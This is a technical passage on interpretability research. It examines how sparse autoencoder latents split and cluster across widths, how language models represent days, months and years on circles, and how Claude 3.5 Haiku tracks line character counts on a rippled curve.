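To say that one latent "split into" eleven, one needs a way to match latents between SAEs. Bricken and colleagues compared activations, linking two latents if they tended to be active on the same tokens. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared decoder directions instead. If vᵢ is a decoder direction in the larger SAE and the uⱼ are those in the smaller one, the score of latent i is

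sᵢ = maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, uⱼ)

The two sets of directions can be compared without alignment because both SAEs reconstruct the same activation vectors. The score isn't symmetric. Matching 1,536 latents against 768 gives 1,536 scores, while matching the 768 against the 1,536 gives 768.

Decoder similarity takes less compute to calculate than activation similarity, and the two mostly agree for latents with similar decoder directions. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, Leask and colleagues report a coefficient of determination of 0.87 between the two measures.

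Their main SAEs reconstruct the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and have between 768 and 98,304 latents. A latent for "with" in the 1,536-latent SAE has a cosine of 0.99 with one in the 768-latent SAE, and the two are active on much the same inputs. For a "make sure" latent in the larger SAE, the closest match in the smaller one has a cosine of only 0.35 and responds to words like "suggest" and "note".

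Even between SAEs of equal width, 6% of latents had no partner in the other SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Between the 768-latent and 1,536-latent SAEs, 43% of the larger SAE's latents had no such partner.

### Stitching one SAE into another

An unmatched latent might carry information that the small SAE lacks, or it might be of no use to that SAE. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier write-up of the same project, Bussmann and Leask tested this by inserting each of the 1,536 latents into the 768-latent SAE, one at a time, and measuring the change in squared reconstruction error.

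| Highest cosine with any latent in the small SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

The latents in the first row are called "novel" latents and those in the second "reconstruction" latents. Inserting all 657 novel latents together into the small SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE's error is about 18% lower than the small SAE's, so the novel latents alone account for roughly half of the improvement.

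Adding a latent to the small SAE can increase the error because the small SAE already supplies most of that latent's contribution, and the sum then overshoots. Suppose the small SAE leaves an error r on some input, and the new latent adds z·v, where v has length 1. The squared error changes by z² − 2z(r · v), so it falls only if r · v, the error along v, is more than z/2. Suppose also that the correct contribution is z·v, and that the small SAE approximates it as closely as possible with one latent, whose direction has cosine c with v. The error along v is then z(1 − c²), so the new latent reduces the squared error only if c is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

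Bussmann and Leask chose 0.7 by looking at the results and call it somewhat arbitrary, but this idealised calculation gives almost the same boundary. It also suggests why the boundary can vary. Leask and colleagues found that 0.4 worked better in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. If three perpendicular latents in the small SAE each have a cosine of 0.41 with v, they jointly cover half of v's squared length, and inserting the new latent gains nothing. Nobody has checked whether this explains the lower boundary in Gemma.

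Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents, so Leask and colleagues linked latents in the two SAEs whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, and then swapped whole linked groups. The swaps nearly always reduced the number of active latents. Most individual swaps increased the reconstruction error, but when they moved step by step from one width to the next, inserting the novel latents first, the swaps reduced it on average.

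Bussmann and Leask also built hybrid SAEs almost entirely from latents that were novel when added, and retrained the decoder. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But these hybrids activate many more latents per token. A hybrid with 10,485 latents activates 109.7 per token, while an ordinary SAE with 12,288 activates 44.1. The refinements left out of the hybrids seem mainly to keep the number of active latents down, much like the extra latents on the circle.

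However, a novel latent can still belong to a feature that other latents already represent. If 16 latents already span an eight-dimensional feature, a new direction along the diagonal of its axes has a cosine of only 0.35 with the nearest of them. It would count as novel under the threshold, although inserting it would increase the error. This pattern was rare between these two narrow SAEs, since only 29 of the 657 novel latents increased the error. A partly covered manifold is harder to detect, because adding latents for it would reduce the error, just as adding latents for a new feature does.

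### Clusters without a continuum

A general concept with discrete subtypes also produces clusters of decoder directions. Suppose every landmark in San Francisco has a vector p + cᵢ, where p represents the city and cᵢ the landmark, and that p and all the cᵢ are perpendicular to each other and equally long. Any two landmarks have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If p is twice as long as the cᵢ, the similarity is 0.8. A small SAE could use one latent along p and a large SAE one per landmark, which would look like feature splitting even though nothing varies continuously.

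Decoder directions can cluster even when the features themselves have perpendicular directions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe two features as a hierarchy when one, the child, is present only if the other, the parent, is present too. They trained an SAE with four latents on a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one exactly. They then allowed feature 1 to occur only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 no longer activated when feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of both features' directions. They call this feature absorption.

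This arrangement lowers the L1 penalty. An input that contains both features needs a total activation of 2 with separate latents, but only √2, or 1.41, with a single latent pointing along their sum. The two latents' decoder directions then have a cosine of 0.71, although the features themselves are orthogonal. If two child features absorbed the same parent, their latents would have a cosine of 0.5 with each other.

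Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including TopK SAEs, and it became more common with greater width and lower L0. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent is active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a linear classifier trained to detect an initial "s". Switching the "short" latent off greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when they removed only the component of the latent's direction that lay along the classifier's, so the latent was carrying the spelling information.

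Absorption this weak can't explain a visible cluster, though. The "short" latent's overlap is small, but it compensates by being about five times as active as the usual "s" latent. If two latents each had a cosine of 0.12 with the same parent direction, the shared part would add only about 0.01 to the cosine between them. To produce cosines of 0.5 or more, the absorbed parent has to make up a large part of each latent's direction, as it does in the toy model. The spelling feature here doesn't, though a strong topic such as San Francisco might.

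Leask and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a latent in a larger SAE can combine several latents from a smaller one. In their example of coloured shapes, a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, and activates two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE has nine latents, one for each combination, and activates only one. If colour and shape are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", and 0.5 with "blue circle". This would explain why refinements can have several parents, as Bricken and colleagues observed.

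Leask and colleagues found evidence for composition by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. The second SAE rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from components including ones for science, famous people and Germany. On average, it used four components per latent and explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

### Telling a continuum from a hierarchy

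Composition and tiling can produce exactly the same directions. On a circle with four latents, a new latent midway between two neighbours has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, just like "blue square" with "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues describe such a latent as an "interpolation or composition". The cosine between two latents therefore can't distinguish composition from tiling, but the cosines within a cluster are more informative. Subtypes that share only a parent should all be about equally similar to one another, as in the landmark example. Latents on a curve should have an order, with high similarity between neighbours and lower similarity between latents further apart.

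Comparing SAEs of different widths can also help distinguish a continuum from a hierarchy. As an SAE tiles a circle more finely, the cosine between neighbouring decoder directions keeps rising. A hierarchy with a fixed number of subtypes should stop splitting once each subtype has its own latent. But continued splitting doesn't prove that there is a continuum, because a hierarchy can have many levels and "the" can occur in hundreds of contexts. An end to splitting doesn't rule out a continuum either, as the experiments with varying radius showed.

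A reader commenting on the stitching post proposed checking which latents are active together. Three latents that split from one probably span a subspace if they are often active together in varying proportions, and are probably alternatives within a category if they almost never are. This test works for a small group of latents that spans a plane, but it fails under tiling, because latents on distant arcs of the same circle are never active together. It also fails under absorption, because the parent feature's latent is inactive exactly when the parent and child features are both present.

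The more direct test is to collect inputs that activate any latent in the cluster, project their activation vectors onto the subspace spanned by the decoder directions, and see whether the points fill the gaps between those directions. If the cluster reflects a continuum, inputs with intermediate meanings should land between the directions, in order of meaning. If it reflects a hierarchy, the points should form separate clumps, and the space between two clumps should have no consistent meaning. Neither Bricken and colleagues nor Templeton and colleagues report such a test for the clusters described here.

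The reader suggested the days of the week as a test case and expected one latent to split first into three and then into seven. According to a reply from the project, a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE did split into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday latent's direction was close to the mean of the individual days' directions, which fits both a category with seven members and a ring whose centre is away from the origin. Three other latents were active on more than one day, but the reply does not list which days they combined. A latent for Tuesday and Wednesday would be better evidence of a cycle than one for Saturday and Sunday, which could just represent the weekend as a category.

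## Days, months and years in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues were the first to use clusters of decoder directions to search for features with more than one dimension. They grouped an SAE's latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and checked whether the result was a shape that simpler features couldn't explain. They found circles of days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle of years in GPT-2.

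### Clustering the decoder directions

Engels and colleagues expected a large SAE to use many latents for a feature that fills a plane, because the sparsity penalty favours tiling. The directions of these latents would lie close together in that plane, so linking latents with similar directions should group that feature's latents and exclude others.

For GPT-2, they applied spectral clustering to the roughly 25,000 latents of an existing SAE trained on layer 7. This method builds a network in which more similar latents have stronger links, then divides it into a preset number of groups with few strong links between them. They measured similarity by the angle between decoder directions and set the number of clusters to 1,000, for an average of about 25 latents each.

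Spectral clustering proved difficult on the 65,536 latents of the SAE they had trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, so they used a simpler graph method:

1. Link each latent to the two latents whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity with its own.
2. Delete every link with a cosine below 0.5.
3. Treat each set of latents that remains connected, directly or through others, as a cluster.

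This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents. The weekday cluster remained when the threshold changed moderately. A very low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster, while a very high one left each latent in its own. Changing the number of links per latent made little difference.

Engels and colleagues argue that the subspaces of different clusters are nearly perpendicular, because every pair of latents from different clusters has a cosine below the threshold. That doesn't follow at a threshold as high as 0.5. Take two latents in one cluster with a cosine of 0.9, and a latent from another cluster whose cosines with them are 0.3 and −0.1. All the cosines between the clusters are small, yet 81% of the outside latent's squared length lies in the plane of the other two, because that plane also contains the direction of their difference. (Bhalla and colleagues later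 found that decoder cosines fail to group latents by manifold in Llama 3.1 8B.)

The method also depends on the SAE having tiled the feature. Four latents that point along the positive and negative axes of a plane have pairwise cosine similarities of 0 or −1, so no threshold above zero would link them. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, SAEs trained on shells of varying radius used about four latents. A search by decoder similarity would miss any language-model feature that an SAE represents this way.

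### Seven directions on a ring

The days of the week show why the choice of clustering rule matters. In an idealised weekday circle, seven decoder directions of length 1, one for each day, are evenly spaced. Each direction has a cosine of 0.62 with two of the others, −0.22 with another two and −0.90 with the remaining two. The seven vectors sum to zero, so each direction's cosines with the other six sum to −1, and the average over all pairs is −1/6.

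The graph method recovers this ring because each latent's two closest matches are its neighbours, their cosines of 0.62 are above 0.5, and the links connect all seven latents in a closed chain. Two thirds of all pairs have negative cosines, so a rule that required every pair in a cluster to be similar would reject the ring, as would a rule based on the average cosine.

In a real SAE, the day latents also have something in common, because each reconstructs a day-of-the-week token. Suppose each decoder direction is the sum of a shared vector of length r, perpendicular to the plane of the circle, and a vector of length 1 that points to its place on the circle. The cosine similarity between two decoder directions separated by an angle Δ on the circle is then (r² + cos Δ)/(r² + 1).

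| Length of shared part (r) | Neighbours | Two days apart | Three days apart | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The shared part must be about 1.7 times as long as the circular part for every pair to have a cosine above 0.5. In the GPT-2 search, Engels and colleagues inspected by eye the 500 or so clusters with the highest average pairwise cosine. A ring with no shared part would have ranked near the bottom.

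Links between neighbours can also join largely unrelated latents. If A is similar to B and B to C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C point in nearly opposite directions. This lets the method work on a ring, but it probably also helps explain how some clusters grew to hundreds of latents. Engels and colleagues tried grouping latents by how often they were active together instead, and got no interesting clusters.

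### Reconstructing from one cluster

The next step isolates what a cluster contributes. For a cluster C, run the SAE on many activation vectors and keep only the terms that belong to C:

x̂_C = Σ zⱼvⱼ, summed over the latents j in C

Engels and colleagues discarded inputs on which no latent in the cluster was active, and plotted the remaining reconstructions along their principal components. The procedure worked almost perfectly on synthetic data. They drew points from two circles in perpendicular planes, trained an SAE with 64 latents on them, and grouped the latents into two clusters. Each cluster contained the latents of one circle. This was an easy case because any two latents from different circles had a cosine similarity close to 0.

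In the language models, the circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity, which also set the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues think of the shape as a cone. The shared part in the calculation above would produce this shape if the strength of the feature varied.

These plots show reconstructions, which are limited to what the SAE's latents can represent. If a cluster has seven latents and each is active alone on its own day, all the reconstructions lie on seven rays, even if some of the original activation vectors lie between them. The plots can therefore show that the days are in order around a circle, but a gap in a plot doesn't prove that the network has no activations there.

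### Two tests for irreducibility

A two-dimensional shape might still consist of two simpler features. To check for this, Engels and colleagues turned their definition of irreducibility into two numbers they could calculate for any two-dimensional cloud of points f.

The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Here a and b are the two coordinates of the points after a rotation, I is their mutual information (how much knowing one reveals about the other), and the minimum is taken over all rotations. If the cloud consists of two independent features, some rotation lines them up with the axes and the index falls to 0. In practice, they tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid.

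The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The mixture index is the largest share of points that can fall within a narrow band around a single line, defined by a vector v and a number c. The width of the band scales with the typical distance of the points from the line and with ε, which was set to 0.1. If two features are never active together, each has its own line, so at least one line contains half or more of the points. The index was 64% for one synthetic mixture and 18% for a synthetic shape that the test was meant to accept. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

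Neither index distinguishes well between a continuous circle and seven isolated points. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band lies just inside the edge and contains about 22% of them. For seven equally common points on the same circle, the best band contains two of the seven, or 29%. The seven points also have high mutual information, at least 1.95 bits under any rotation, because one coordinate nearly determines the other. Yet they are reducible under the strict definition, since a line through any two points contains a fixed share of the inputs. These figures ignore noise and varying intensity, but they suggest that a good score is weak evidence of a continuum. Engels and colleagues note that the indices don't require continuity, though continuity would lower the mixture index.

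### How the circles ranked

In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found clusters whose reconstructions placed the days, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

They then scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by averaging each index over up to four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5), and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M). Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When they combined the indices differently, days came 8th and years 12th but months only 105th, so the rank of months depends a good deal on the formula.

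The researchers had already picked out the three circles by eye when they calculated these ranks, so the ranking is more a check on the indices than an independent discovery. The indices did fairly well on days and years. But no one could interpret many of the other clusters with high scores, and the paper doesn't settle whether these were features in more than two dimensions, failures of the clustering, or nothing meaningful. It is also unclear whether the search found so few circles because language models contain few of them.

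### Changing the day inside the model

A circle in a plot might play no part in what the model does. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month problems, such as "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

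GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, which would get 7 and 12 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. The interventions used the two larger models.

The researchers took the top five principal components of the activation vectors at the starting day's token and fitted a linear map from them to a circle, with each day at its proper angle. They then moved the representation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt with that starting day, and usually more effectively than replacing only the five components. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token.

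The same intervention also worked in the plane found by clustering the Mistral SAE. Engels and colleagues subtracted the logit (the model's raw score) of the answer for the new day from that of the original answer, so a negative difference means the new answer has the higher logit. At layer 8, the average difference was −2.58 for the circle fitted directly to the activations and −2.01 for the circle in the SAE's plane. At those differences, the new answer is roughly 13 and 7 times as likely as the original, respectively.

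When the researchers used the two layer 8 circles at layer 6, the directly fitted circle stopped working, averaging 0.029, while the SAE's circle averaged −2.32. They take this as a hint that the SAE found something closer to the model's own feature. Another possible explanation is that the fitted circle, which came from a narrow set of arithmetic prompts, relied on details specific to layer 8. Either way, the SAE's plane contained day-of-the-week information that Mistral used.

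But a model can represent months on a circle without doing arithmetic by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a later model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions such as "what is six months after August?" The model represents August on a circle of months at the word itself. At the end of the prompt, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons in layer 18 that it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February.

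Feucht and colleagues found evidence for the intermediate 14 by transplanting part of the model's internal state between prompts. When they moved the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. At layer 18, they found the periods of decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, and a circle of answers emerged reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

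This fits the intervention results, because moving a point on the input circle changes which month the model uses, and the model can then convert that month to a number and add. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That claim now looks too strong, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody has shown that Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B uses the same method.

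### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues observed that the days mostly sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent corners. In Mistral, however, they found a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and one of "winter" between December and January. These are sensible intermediate points, but they are also separate words with their own meanings.

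For a better test, they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and looked at their activation vectors in layer 30 of Mistral 7B. The vector for the early phrase shifted towards Sunday, and the vector for the late phrase shifted towards Tuesday. They concluded that Mistral can place intermediate times in their expected positions on the circle.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated this kind of test with controls, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the representation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation due to the hour (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

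They also asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of Wednesday along the circle barely changed the predicted hour. Moving it equally far in the off-circle direction that separated late from early times changed the prediction by one or two hours. So the model represents the time of day off the circle.

The gaps between days also remained in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and the activation vectors fell into seven clusters. This is close to a direct test for a continuum, which the Bricken and Templeton clusters lacked, and the days of the week did not form one.

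Some evidence points the other way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits smooth curves through the average activations for days and months in Llama 3.1 8B. Distances along these curves closely track distances along matching curves through the model's output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of moving around the ring depends on the layer. At layer 28, close to the output, the model's behaviour changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, it stayed nearly constant around each day and changed quickly in between. A curve can be drawn through any seven points, and the layer 2 results suggest that the stretches between them are unlike the activations the early part of the model normally processes.

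Discrete days would be much easier for an SAE to represent. Seven points of varying intensity form seven rays, and Dorrell's result implies that an ideal L1 SAE needs only one latent per ray. The published SAEs roughly match this. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, an Alignment Forum post, compares SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest SAE's weekday latent splits by day, and the largest SAE has seven latents that are each active on one day, plus three that are active on every day. If the days formed a continuum that the SAE was still tiling, one would expect latents for parts of days or for the boundary between two days, but the post reports none.

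Unlike the latents for days and months, most year latents are active on a range of years or on a pattern such as the start and end of decades. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few latents for single years. When the post includes the latents for ranges, the decoder directions line up in chronological order around an arc. This looks more like tiling, with latents covering overlapping stretches of a scale and the stretches getting shorter as the SAE grows. The ordering extends to latents that aren't about dates. By the same angle, a latent for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and one for Donald Trump comes later. The post's clustering method, which grouped latents after flattening their directions with UMAP, recovered the years but missed the weekdays and months.

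### Cluster size and dimension

In 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi studied the same two SAEs to measure how redundant their clusters are. They again used spectral clustering for GPT-2. For Mistral 7B, they linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. For every cluster of more than three latents, they counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance among its decoder directions, then divided the number of latents by that count. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B.

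The 80% cutoff produces a ratio above 1 even when a cluster has no surplus latents. For example, seven perpendicular decoder directions include no surplus, because none of them could be replaced by the others. Principal component analysis subtracts their mean and leaves six equally important components, and five of these are enough to pass 80%. The ratio is 7/5, or 1.4. For other cluster sizes above three, perpendicular directions give ratios between 1.25 and 1.5. Adding a shared part to every direction, as in a category with unrelated subtypes, doesn't change the ratio, because subtracting the mean removes that part.

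Two components are enough to describe seven directions around a ring, so their ratio is 3.5. The GPT-2 median falls between that value and the value for perpendicular directions, while the Mistral median is only slightly above the perpendicular value.

A hierarchy of topics can produce a ratio like Mistral's even if the directions don't lie on a curve. Suppose a cluster of eight latents covers two subtopics with four latents each, and that the overall topic, the subtopic and the latent's own meaning contribute equally to each direction. The difference between the subtopics then accounts for 45% of the variance, and five components are enough to pass 80%, so the ratio is 8/5, or 1.6. The medians therefore show that the directions in a typical cluster are unevenly spread and occupy fewer dimensions than there are latents, especially in GPT-2, but not how many of the clusters are manifolds.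 They also don't support a comparison between the two models, because the clustering methods differed and the Mistral SAE had about 285 active latents per token, against 60 for GPT-2.

Directions that are redundant in this sense can still make the SAE's activations sparser. With only four latents for the weekday circle, six of the seven days would need two active latents instead of one. Dalili and Mahdavi want to avoid the extra latents, and they use the ratios to motivate an autoencoder whose units are whole subspaces. One of these subspaces contained the full ring of months in Mistral 7B.

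To tell whether this kind of redundancy takes latents away from other features, we would need to know what share of all latents belongs to such clusters and how that share changes as the SAE gets wider. We can't calculate either from median ratios for one SAE per model.

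## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The days of the week leave wide gaps on their ring. The number of characters since the last line break takes about 150 closely spaced values, so it is a more promising candidate for a continuum. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, represents this count. They found a curve that winds through six dimensions and ten latents that tile it. They also traced how the model uses the curve to decide where to end lines.

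### The line-breaking task

Source code, emails and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To predict such text, a model has to predict the line breaks, although it receives tokens as numbers that don't indicate how long each token is. In one test prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last line has 42 characters so far, ending with "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break. A shorter word, such as "tin", would fit on the line.

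The model therefore needs the length of the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the word it is about to predict. Gurnee and colleagues made test texts by removing the line breaks from prose and adding new ones so that each line ended at the last word boundary within k characters, with k from 15 to 150. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

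### Ten latents along a curve

The latents came from a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE whose latents span several layers. The researchers averaged each latent's activation at every character count and looked for latents whose average varied a lot with the count. Ten latents had smooth, hill-shaped profiles that peaked at successive counts, with wider hills at higher counts. At most counts two neighbouring latents are active, so the relative strength of their activations can indicate a position between the two peaks.

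Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activation vectors at each of the 150 counts to see the shape without relying on latents. Six principal components explain 95% of the variance in these averages. In the first three components, the averages follow a twisting curve that resembles a helix. It has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of about 6. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

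A simpler test, predicting the count from a weighted sum of the activations, would have missed the curve. After layer 1, such a sum predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. A fit this good only requires a direction along which the count rises steadily, and the activations can have one whether they lie along a straight line or a curve.

The plots show averages, which could change smoothly even if individual activation vectors fell into a few clusters, as long as the share of tokens in each cluster changed gradually. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two latents were both active, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for roughly 45 to 65. This suggests that the activation vector lay between clusters, but it is only one token. Classifiers that predicted the count from individual vectors had a typical error of 5 characters, and ten clusters of 15 characters each would produce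 an error almost as small. A plot of individual vectors, like the one that showed the gaps between weekdays, would be a stricter test.

### Why the curve ripples

A single direction is poorly suited to representing 150 values. If neighbouring counts are far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 has to be much longer than the vector for 1. Transformers normalise their activation vectors, which removes most of the information in their length. The counts must then be distinguished mainly by angle, and a straight line spans at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts perfectly, but would take 150 dimensions.

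Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve as a compromise between these extremes. It bends back and forth, or "ripples", through a few dimensions, which makes it longer without moving it further from the origin. Nearby counts still have similar vectors, while counts further apart are easier to distinguish than they would be on a plain arc.

The idea of ripples goes back to Chris Olah. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, he and Josh Batson trained a toy model on many features spaced evenly around a circle, and varied how close two angles had to be to activate the same features. Gurnee and colleagues cite this work as having predicted ripples. Olah returned to the idea in his 2024 note for Anthropic on complicated embeddings, but didn't use the word "ripples".

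### Cosine similarity along a rippled curve

On a rippled curve, the average vectors for two nearby counts have a high cosine similarity. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls, becomes negative and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", a term from signal processing, and they also found it in the decoder directions of the ten latents.

The paper explains ringing with an idealised example. In it, each point on a circle should be similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to every other point. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions, but fitting the arrangement into five produces ringing.

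Any pattern of similarity that depends only on the distance around the circle is a sum of waves: a constant, a wave with one cycle per turn, a wave with two cycles, and so on. The constant takes up one dimension and each wave takes up two, so five dimensions have room for the constant and the first two waves. If the desired peak is very narrow, these terms have nearly equal weight, and the cosine similarity of two points θ apart is

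(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

| Angle apart (θ) | Plain circle | Five-dimensional loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.20 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.05 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.20 |

A sum of a few waves can cross zero but can't stay there, so the similarity falls below zero and then rises again. Giving the faster waves less weight can prevent the negative values. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the similarity never falls below zero, but the cosine between points 30 degrees apart rises from 0.75 to 0.83. In a fixed number of dimensions, distinguishing neighbours more sharply causes more ringing.

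Character counts form an interval instead of a circle, and the model represents high counts less precisely, so the real curve can't match this formula exactly. The match is still fairly close, since waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components. Ripples also appeared in a simulation that didn't use waves. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest, and let the points settle.

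Ripples make clusters of decoder directions harder to recognise. If ten latents are evenly spaced around a plain circle, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.81. On the five-dimensional loop it is 0.65, and adding a third wave, for seven dimensions, lowers it to 0.37. The threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B would link neighbouring latents on the first two curves but not on the third. Latents can also have a positive cosine similarity without being neighbours, since points on opposite sides of the five-dimensional loop have a similarity of 0.20.

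### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line break, a separate family of latents represents the width of the line that just ended. These latents also tile a curve, and the model compares the two curves in its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and gives the most weight to those whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

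Gurnee and colleagues trained one set of probes for the 150 possible character counts and another for the 150 possible line widths. In the residual stream, the probe for count i was most similar to the probe for width k when i equaled k, but their cosine was still only about 0.25. After they multiplied the count probes by one attention head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix, the highest cosine rose to almost 1 and occurred where i was slightly smaller than k. This "boundary head" therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

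The comparison requires a representation with more than one dimension. Rotating a circle moves every point forward by the same amount, so a linear map can line up each count with a slightly larger width. This also works on the five-dimensional loop if the second wave rotates twice as fast as the first. In one dimension, a linear map can only rescale the values, so the dot product would be proportional to the count times the width, which has no peak where the two match.

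One head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. Other boundary heads use different offsets, and their summed output separates the two cases. This sum forms a curve for the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions hold 92% of the curve's variance. Near the end of the model, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary that the researchers derived from average vectors predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

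The boundary head also shows a limit of cosine similarity. The model compares count and width directly, even though the cosine between their directions is 0.25, which would usually suggest that they have little to do with each other. A clustering method based on cosines would probably put the latents for count and width in different groups.

### Interventions on the curve

Gurnee and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the model needs the count subspace. In the first, they set the top principal components of the average count vectors to zero in an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere.

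The second intervention changed the count instead of erasing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the researchers subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average vector for a different count. They did this in three early layers and adjusted the previous token to match. The model then predicted a line break or a word according to the new count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to produce this effect. Similar interventions on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining also changed the prediction.

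A third experiment changed the input text. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a point where it might make sense to restart the count, and the researchers had noticed that some counting heads attend to it. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a line break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect mostly resembled code or delimiters, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to have larger effects.

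These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the subspace and the heads that read it. They don't test the ten latents, because the interventions used averages of activation vectors and would have given the same results if four or forty latents had covered the curve.

### What the latents contributed

The researchers' first attempt, using probes and interventions without latents, made little progress. They didn't yet know that the model represents line width separately from the current count, or that it represents the width only at line breaks. They learned these two facts from the latents and from a diagram showing which latents influence others on a single prompt. Their account of the last steps, where the planned word "aluminum" affects the decision, also relies mainly on latents.

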